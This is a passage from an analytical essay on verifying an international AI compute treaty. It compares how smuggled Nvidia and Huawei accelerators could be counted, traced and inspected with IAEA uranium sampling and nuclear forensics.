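The Tampa and Houston chip counts come from Epoch's list. The Super Micro count is the $510 million divided by Epoch's price per chip. For the Lui case, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports an order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, which would hold about 8,500 accelerators if each had eight.

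Dollar totals are also misleading in other ways. The Houston total covers more than 7,000 chips, but only about a quarter of them are believed to have arrived. Black-market prices may be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the Financial Times' $1 billion of sales represents fewer chips than $1 billion of purchases from the manufacturer would.

The ALX Solutions case in Los Angeles adds about 1,600 chips, bringing the number that US prosecutors say went to China to roughly 29,000, or 6% of Epoch's median of 466,000. Counting everything Super Micro sold to Company-1, about 80,000 chips by Epoch's conversion, raises the total to 92,000, or 20%. Singapore's fraud cases would add perhaps 15,600. The 1,776 chips in Hsu's plea deal are only 0.4% of the median, though Sun's guilty plea could raise that share considerably if a court establishes how many Super Micro servers reached China.

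The 20% figure largely reflects Epoch's assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. Epoch also based its estimate partly on these same prosecutions, so the figure is not a measured detection rate. Across Epoch's whole range, the 92,000 chips could be between 8% and 44% of the total smuggled.

### Chips made minus chips accounted for

Auditors can use reconciliation to estimate how many chips are unaccounted for without guessing how many smugglers escape notice. They start with the number of chips made or delivered, then subtract those that inspectors can find and those known to have been scrapped.

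Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed shows how hard the gap can be to interpret. According to Grunewald, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, and Nvidia found about 86,000, which left 50,000 missing. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't say how many it had found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

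Epoch's list includes the 50,000 missing chips, which make up 39% of its H100-equivalents. Epoch had already allowed for the possibility that none of them went to China, so its estimate would fall by less than 39% if Nvidia is right.

Chips can also be missing from data centres without being hidden. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for shipment to the mainland. An auditor who compared sales with the chips running in data centres would count all 600,000 as missing.

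In a count of all the world's chips, even a small percentage error amounts to many chips. Suppose manufacturers' records show 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors find 19.8 million, a gap of 200,000. If the production records could be wrong by 1% in either direction, the true gap is between zero and 400,000. The inspectors can't tell whether they have found a bookkeeping mistake or a secret cluster larger than most companies own.

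Epoch AI (2026) reports that it corrected its database of chip owners in April because it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. The mistake had inflated the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents (5%), more than Epoch's median estimate of all the chips smuggled to China.

Random miscounts matter much less than systematic mistakes like this one. If 2,000 sites each hold 10,000 chips and each count is typically off by 100, the errors mostly cancel, and the total of 20 million is typically off by only about 4,500. Errors in the same direction at every site add up instead, and unrecorded scrapping is an obvious possible source. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, owners would replace 90,000 of those chips a year, and any they threw away without telling the registry would look like missing chips.

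This would be a serious problem for a treaty limiting AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 200,000 H100s would be 12,500 times the size limit. At 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, about 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak, it would reach the training limit in about three and a half hours. In addition to accounting for chips, the proposal calls for intelligence gathering, power monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

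Matching serial numbers would help more than improving the totals, because two errors of 10,000 chips in opposite directions cancel out in a total but not in a list of individual chips.

### Estimating a total from serial numbers

Serial numbers can also be used to estimate how many units exist when nobody has the production records. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the numbers on captured tanks. If a factory numbers its products from 1 upwards and investigators find *k* of them at random, the highest number being *m*, a good estimate of the total is

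N ≈ m + m/k − 1

The highest number found, *m*, is probably a little below the highest number made, so the formula assumes that the gap above *m* is about as large as the average gap between the finds below it.

None of the smuggling estimates above uses this method, so the following example is invented. Investigators find five accelerator cards numbered 1,200, 3,450, 4,100, 6,800 and 9,000. The estimated total is 9,000 + 9,000/5 − 1, or 10,799 cards. With only five finds, the total could plausibly be as high as 16,400, the upper 95% confidence limit. With 20 finds and a highest number of 10,300, the estimate would be almost the same, at 10,814, but the upper limit would fall to about 12,000.

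The formula works only if the numbering is consecutive. If the manufacturer used only every tenth number, the true total in the first example would be nearer 1,080. Many companies also build a date or factory code into their serial numbers, and an investigator would have to work out the code before using the formula.

It is just as important that the chips be found at random, and seized chips rarely are. If all five cards came from one pallet and were numbered 8,996 to 9,000, the formula would still give 10,799, although the investigators would in effect have made one find. The 85 A100s that agents opened in New Jersey should count as much closer to one find than to 85. Copied labels are another problem. Allen quotes a December 2024 report that smugglers had duplicated the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

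Even with perfect data, the formula estimates how many units the manufacturer made, and smuggled chips are only some of those. It would add little for Nvidia, whose sales are fairly well known. It could be more useful for Huawei if the company numbers its cards in sequence, because outsiders can only estimate its Ascend output and its stock of TSMC dies.

Investigators could estimate the number of smuggled chips by comparing two lists, as ecologists estimate an animal population by tagging some animals and seeing how many turn up in a later sample. Suppose suppliers' records identify 2,000 accelerators that smugglers diverted to China, and a separate survey there records the serial numbers of 500 smuggled accelerators. If 25 of the 500 are on the suppliers' list, that list covers about 5% of the smuggled chips, and the total is about 40,000. The calculation works only if chips on the suppliers'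 list are just as likely as other smuggled chips to appear in the survey.

This would replace Epoch's borrowed detection rate with a measured one. The hard part is reading serial numbers in China. Many of the marketplace listings that Grunewald and Fist found included photographs of the goods, and some labels may be legible. But sellers would have strong reason to hide the labels once they knew investigators were collecting serial numbers.

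## Whether chips leave a trace that inspectors could find

When someone removes an accelerator from a building, its serial number and secret key go with it. Uranium is harder to remove completely, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks countries' declarations about their nuclear material, can sometimes tell that it was in a place long after it is gone. This is close to detecting a persistent trace, so it is a useful standard for judging the evidence that chips leave.

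### Wiping a room for uranium

The IAEA's *Swipe Check* describes the method, which is called environmental sampling. Inspectors open a sealed kit at the site, put on fresh gloves, wipe surfaces in several places with cotton cloths and seal the cloths in bags. The cloths go to a laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, where filtered, pressurised air keeps out dust. Staff there remove the names of the country and site before sending samples to partner laboratories, and add test samples to check the partners' work. The instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium.

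The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* describes two ways laboratories analyse the cloths. Bulk analysis measures everything on the cloth together, which is more sensitive but gives only an average. Particle analysis measures one speck at a time and identifies its isotopes, the forms of an element that differ in mass. Natural uranium contains 0.72% uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need, and enrichment raises that share.

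Suppose a cloth holds 99 specks of natural uranium and one speck of the same size that is 60% uranium-235. The average across all the specks is 1.3% uranium-235, less than most power reactors use. Measuring the enriched speck alone gives strong evidence that someone somewhere enriched uranium far beyond what a power station needs. Analysing a particle can also show how old the uranium is and whether it has been inside a reactor.

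Inspectors improvised the method in Iraq in the 1990s. They could not take ordinary samples from a bombed nuclear facility, so they wiped the wreckage with cotton towels. According to the IAEA, samples from Iraq contained uranium with so little uranium-235 that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it. The agency knew of nobody still using that technique, so the inspectors had no reason to expect it. Further inspections led Iraq to disclose its enrichment programme.

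### The workshop in Tehran

The best-documented case with a reluctant host is that of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. Iran had tested centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, in the company's workshop. Iran dismantled the test facility at the end of 2002, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. By then, public reports had led the IAEA to ask questions.

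In February 2003, Iran acknowledged that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but denied that anyone had tested centrifuges there with uranium. Inspectors visited in March, but Iran refused to let them take samples. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) adds that Iran moved equipment to another company and renovated part of the workshop to prevent detection.

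Inspectors took samples in August 2003 and discussed the results with Iranian officials on 16 September, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). The samples contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared stock. On 21 October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002.

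The particles had survived the removal of the equipment and the renovation, but their origin is less clear. Iran said it had never used centrifuges to enrich uranium beyond 1.2%, while some of the particles were enriched to about 70%. It blamed contamination from imported centrifuge parts. After taking about 300 samples at related sites, the IAEA judged in November 2004 that the evidence tended to support this explanation for much of the contamination. The samples therefore contradicted Iran's declaration but did not show that Iran had made highly enriched uranium. Iran was also under pressure from the IAEA's board, which had demanded a full account by the end of October.

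At Turquzabad, another Iranian site, inspectors found a trace after the containers they were interested in had gone. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes satellite images that showed scraping and landscaping there from early November 2018. Samples from February 2019 still contained uranium particles, some of them enriched. The IAEA concluded that the containers had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both. It believes that somebody moved some of the containers away intact in 2018, but it doesn't know where. Iran denies any nuclear activity or storage at the site, and in 2025 it attributed the contamination to sabotage.

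Inspectors can also miss uranium activity. At Lavisan-Shian, Iran had cleared and levelled the ground so thoroughly that the IAEA saw "no verification value" in another visit. At Karaj, inspectors took wipe samples from two instruments that Iran acknowledged having used to measure uranium for its laser enrichment programme, but the IAEA found no uranium particles in them.

Inspectors also had a reason to visit each of these addresses. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA identifies suspect sites partly through tips from national intelligence agencies. Uranium particles are therefore not quite a persistent trace in the strict sense, because a verifier needs to know roughly where to look. A nuclear test comes closer to leaving one, because an international network of about 300 stations picks up its sound waves and airborne particles,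 and analysts work out where it took place.

### Tracing uranium after a seizure

In nuclear forensics, by contrast, investigators already have the material and want to know where it came from. The best-known cases are three seizures of highly enriched uranium. *Nuclear Forensics* (Keegan, Kristo and colleagues) compares the first two, and *Case Studies of a Nuclear Forensics Examination* (Smith, 2021) adds the results for the third.

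| | Ruse, Bulgaria | Paris, France | Chisinau, Moldova |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of seizure | May 1999 | July 2001 | June 2011 |
| Amount | 4 g | About 0.5 g | 4.4 g |
| Uranium-235 | 72.69% | 72.57% | 72.7% |
| Uranium-236 | 12.13% | 12.15% | 12.1% |
| Last chemical purification | Late 1993 | November 1994, within 100 days | December 1992, within a year |

Uranium-236 forms inside reactors, so the high share of it in all three samples shows that they came from recycled reactor fuel. Their unusual mixtures are so similar that they very likely have a common origin. The smugglers' packaging was also alike, down to the yellow wax inside the lead containers. But the first two samples were purified about a year apart, so they came from different batches.

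Scientists could calculate those dates because uranium decays into other elements at a known rate. A die offers no comparable way to measure its age, so examiners have to rely on its process version and the packager's date code, which are much weaker evidence.

Even with all this evidence, investigators could not identify the plant, although Smith reports that they could rule out a North American origin. They also could not tell how much more there was. In each case the holders claimed to have a larger supply for sale, a claim experts found credible but unproven, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2015).

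Customs officers, not the laboratory, found the smuggler in Bulgaria. They noticed a nervous man travelling alone in an exceptionally clean car, and in his bag they found a certificate that mentioned "U235". Investigators in Houston similarly had a stopped shipment and a human source before they examined any accelerators.

Nuclear forensics depends on reference samples as heavily as chip analysis does. After police found uranium ore concentrate in an Australian drug laboratory in 2009, scientists matched its strontium isotopes to a sample from the closed Mary Kathleen mine. In a Lithuanian case, the size, shape and enrichment of four fuel pellets pointed to a type of reactor with only one unit still operating anywhere. Keegan and colleagues warn that a lack of reference data can limit an investigation.

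The IAEA's *Nuclear Forensics in Support of Investigations*, a guide for governments, adds that one measurement is usually not enough to identify a sample, but a combination can identify it or rule out possible sources. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis use the same reasoning when they compare gate pitch, cell height and memory cells.

### What a teardown has in common with each

A chip teardown is much closer to nuclear forensics than to environmental sampling.

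| Question | Environmental sampling | Nuclear forensics | Chip teardown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the object shed a trace? | Yes, handling uranium releases particles | Examiners don't rely on one | No known trace |
| Does the trace outlast removal? | Often, sometimes for years | The evidence stays with the sample | The evidence stays with the chip |
| Can investigators find it without the object? | Yes, if they visit the right place | No | No |
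| Does it reveal use? | Often, through enrichment or time in a reactor | Partly, in the same way | It reveals what the chip is for, but not what anyone did with it |

An accelerator sheds nothing that would help inspectors identify it, because its die is sealed in a package, often under a metal lid. Fans blow dust around a server room, but inspectors can't learn the die's dimensions or its cryptographic key from that dust. There appears to be no published method for using floor wipes from an empty room to establish that H100s once ran there.

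A data centre leaves other signs. If the 2,107 servers in the Super Micro audit had been real and had each drawn 10 kilowatts, they would have needed about 21 megawatts. The power cables and cooling equipment might remain after the servers had gone, and the electricity company would have billing records. An inspector could reasonably infer from these that the building had held a lot of computers, but would need other evidence to infer that they were Nvidia's rather than Huawei's, or that they had trained a model rather than mined Bitcoin.

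Chips compare least favourably with nuclear material as evidence of how they were used. A particle of 60% enriched uranium is a product of the activity that inspectors care about. The equivalent product of an AI training run is a file of model weights, which the operator can copy elsewhere and delete from the machine. A chip's high-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Ageing may show that a chip was used heavily for a year, but a chip that trained a prohibited model ages in the same way as one that answered customers' questions.

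Engineers could create records of use instead. Scher and Thiergart describe data centres that log what their chips do, with a verifier rerunning some of the declared jobs to check the log. They also discuss adding a secure processor to each accelerator to save snapshots of its memory. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. This would give verifiers a trace of a chip's past use, but only on chips that already had the processor, and only if it withstood tampering.

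A chip is easier to identify than uranium in one respect, because a unique key identifies a single accelerator among millions, while scientists can't tell apart two grams of uranium from the same uniform batch. But the key is useful only to someone who can power up the chip and query it.

### Watching chips from the factory onwards

Even if all of this is true, supporters of chip tracking can argue that inspectors don't need particles. Uranium inspectors search for traces partly because countries can enrich uranium in secret. Iran tested up to 19 centrifuges in the Kalaye workshop, according to the IAEA. Nobody can make a 7 nm accelerator in a workshop, because it takes a plant that costs billions of dollars, specialised machines from a few suppliers and high-bandwidth memory that few companies can make. If inspectors could count chips as they left the factory, they would have much less need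 to search for them afterwards.

Scher and Thiergart base their verification proposal on this narrow supply chain. They point out that governments could start physical inspections immediately, without waiting for new chips. Inspectors would count the accelerators at each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none left. Export controls would help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to agree to take part.

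The marks in a chip also last, since nobody can change the gate pitch of a finished die the way they can change uranium's isotope ratios by blending two batches. Somebody has a record of the first buyer of each accelerator that Nvidia sells, so investigators who recover one have a place to start. The violations that matter most involve thousands of chips, and therefore drivers, technicians and accountants who may talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that they have strong precedent and can verify a wide range of claims.

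The history of arms control gives some grounds for optimism. Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear treaty and found no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each. He argues that the main challenges of verifying an AI treaty could become manageable with enough preparation. Governments would need inspection methods that protect companies' secrets, and would need to start with a limited system that they could expand later. Nuclear inspections grew this way, from research reactors to all of a country's nuclear facilities.

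"No known failure" does not rule out violations that nobody discovered. Baker also found that an earlier system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. A chip-tracking system that began with declared data centres would have the same weakness.

The Ascend case is the most awkward for supporters because the diversion happened at the narrowest point in the supply chain, where TSMC is one of the few companies that can make such dies. TSMC knew its customer's name and had the circuit layout on file, yet it apparently still made two to three million dies that ended up with Huawei. Supporters can reply that TSMC was not looking for such orders at the time and that the rules now require it to. They can also point out that TSMC's files reportedly led to Sophgo within weeks once TechInsights had opened a card, though this impressive result depended on having the card.

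### Evidence that arrives late

The opposing argument is that investigators can trace chips only when they have a sample to open, a suspect to question or a manufacturer willing to search its records. In the Ascend case they had a card and TSMC's cooperation, and in Houston they had a source who knew about a warehouse. Nobody found either diversion by examining places where chips might have been.

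This dependence causes delay. The table uses the publicly known dates for three cases. The Super Micro dates come from prosecutors' allegations, which two of the three defendants have not admitted.

| Case | Diversion | Discovery | Charge | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend | Purchases through Sophgo in 2023 and 2024 | October 2024, when the teardown became public | None by early December 2026, though Sophgo joined the Entity List in January 2025 | Up to 21 months to discovery, then more than two years without a charge |
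| Super Micro | $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025, and others from 2024 onwards | Date not public | 17 March 2026 | About 10 to 11 months from the spring 2025 shipments to the charge |
| Houston | First 60 baseboards bought in October 2024 | February 2025, when agents stopped a later shipment | Announced in December 2025 | About 4 months to discovery, then 10 to the announcement |

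These delays are not long for a criminal investigation. The IAEA took longer at Kalaye, where it collected its first samples more than three and a half years after the first uranium tests, but there were still particles to find. By the time a Commerce Department officer visited the Super Micro customer in December 2025, the real servers had allegedly been in China for months, and the main evidence left was the replicas and the camera footage. In Houston, agents seized goods from later orders, but the first 60 baseboards had already reached Hong Kong.

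Delay matters far more if the purpose is to prevent a particular use of the chips than if it is to punish smugglers. The prospect of 20 years in prison may deter a trader even if the trial comes two years later. But the $510 million of Super Micro servers contained about 16,000 accelerators. Even if each were only as fast as an H100, together they would reach the training limit in the treaty proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in less than two days, and an indictment ten months later would not undo the training.

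Supporters reasonably reply that an inspector can learn a great deal from an empty room if a licence places 2,000 servers in it, even though the room holds little evidence of chips that may once have stood there. With a reliable list of where chips should be, the inspector doesn't need a trace. An unanswered location check works in the same way and can raise the alarm within days. This could considerably shorten the delays in the table, at least for newer chips.

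A registry helps inspectors trace only the chips listed in it. Sellers had already delivered millions of accelerators before anyone proposed a registry, and it is hard to establish who later owned many of them. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of around 5,000 chips could train a large model together over a network, so a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

### Proving a violation and proving there are none

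Investigators need only one good example to prove a violation. A TSMC die from 2023 in a single Huawei card would be enough. No number of teardowns can show that a country has no undeclared chips, because that is a claim about every building in the country.

A search that finds no hidden chips is evidence that there are none, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find them. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that another country has a secret cluster, and a search that would find such a cluster half the time finds nothing. The chance that the cluster exists falls only to 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 11%. If the search would have succeeded nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 2%. If it would have succeeded one time in twenty, the chance barely falls, to about 19%.

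The chance that an inspection succeeds is the chance that inspectors visit the right building multiplied by the chance that they detect something there. The chance of detection can stay high after uranium has been removed, but for accelerators it is high only while they are in the racks and falls almost to zero once they leave. A country that expected an inspection could therefore pass it by moving its chips, unless the inspectors arrived without warning or monitored the exits.

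The IAEA has worked on the harder problem for decades and uses environmental sampling mainly to check for undeclared material. Countries must also declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts. These checks sometimes find discrepancies long after the event. In May 2024 the IAEA told Iran that uranium was missing from the accounts of experiments done between 1995 and 2000, and that measurement error could not explain the gap. Iran disputed the finding. Such accounting is possible because uranium does not disappear. Reconciling chip records is similar, but an owner can crush an accelerator or claim to have done so.

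Domestic production outside any registry would undermine chip accounts more seriously than smuggling does. A smuggled H100 leaves a gap in the records because Nvidia made it and somebody should have it, but an Ascend accelerator with dies from SMIC was never in American or Taiwanese records. Inspectors could account for every chip TSMC had ever made and still know nothing about SMIC's output. Location checks wouldn't help either, since Huawei would control the keys.

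A chip factory is hard to hide, but part of its output is easier to hide. SMIC uses the same N+2 process for phone processors and AI accelerators, so inspectors can't tell how many accelerators come out by counting the wafers that go in. For example, a plant that processes 20,000 wafers a month could declare that all of them are for phones. If 1,000 of those wafers (5%) instead carried dies the size of the 910B's, with room for 80 on each wafer and half of them working, the plant would produce 40,000 undeclared working dies a month, enough for 20,000 two-die accelerators like the 910C. The accelerators would also need high-bandwidth memory, so a memory shortage could limit their number, and inspectors could count the memory stacks as a second check.

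This matters for a treaty that limits everyone's computing power. It does not make violations of American export law harder to prove, because China is free to make its own chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring chips from the factory onwards. In China, that would mean letting foreign inspectors into SMIC's plants, and into Hua Hong's if it adopts the same processes, to compare wafers with the declared designs before the wafers are cut into dies. China would also have to declare the accelerators it already had, and inspectors would have no particles to check that declaration against.
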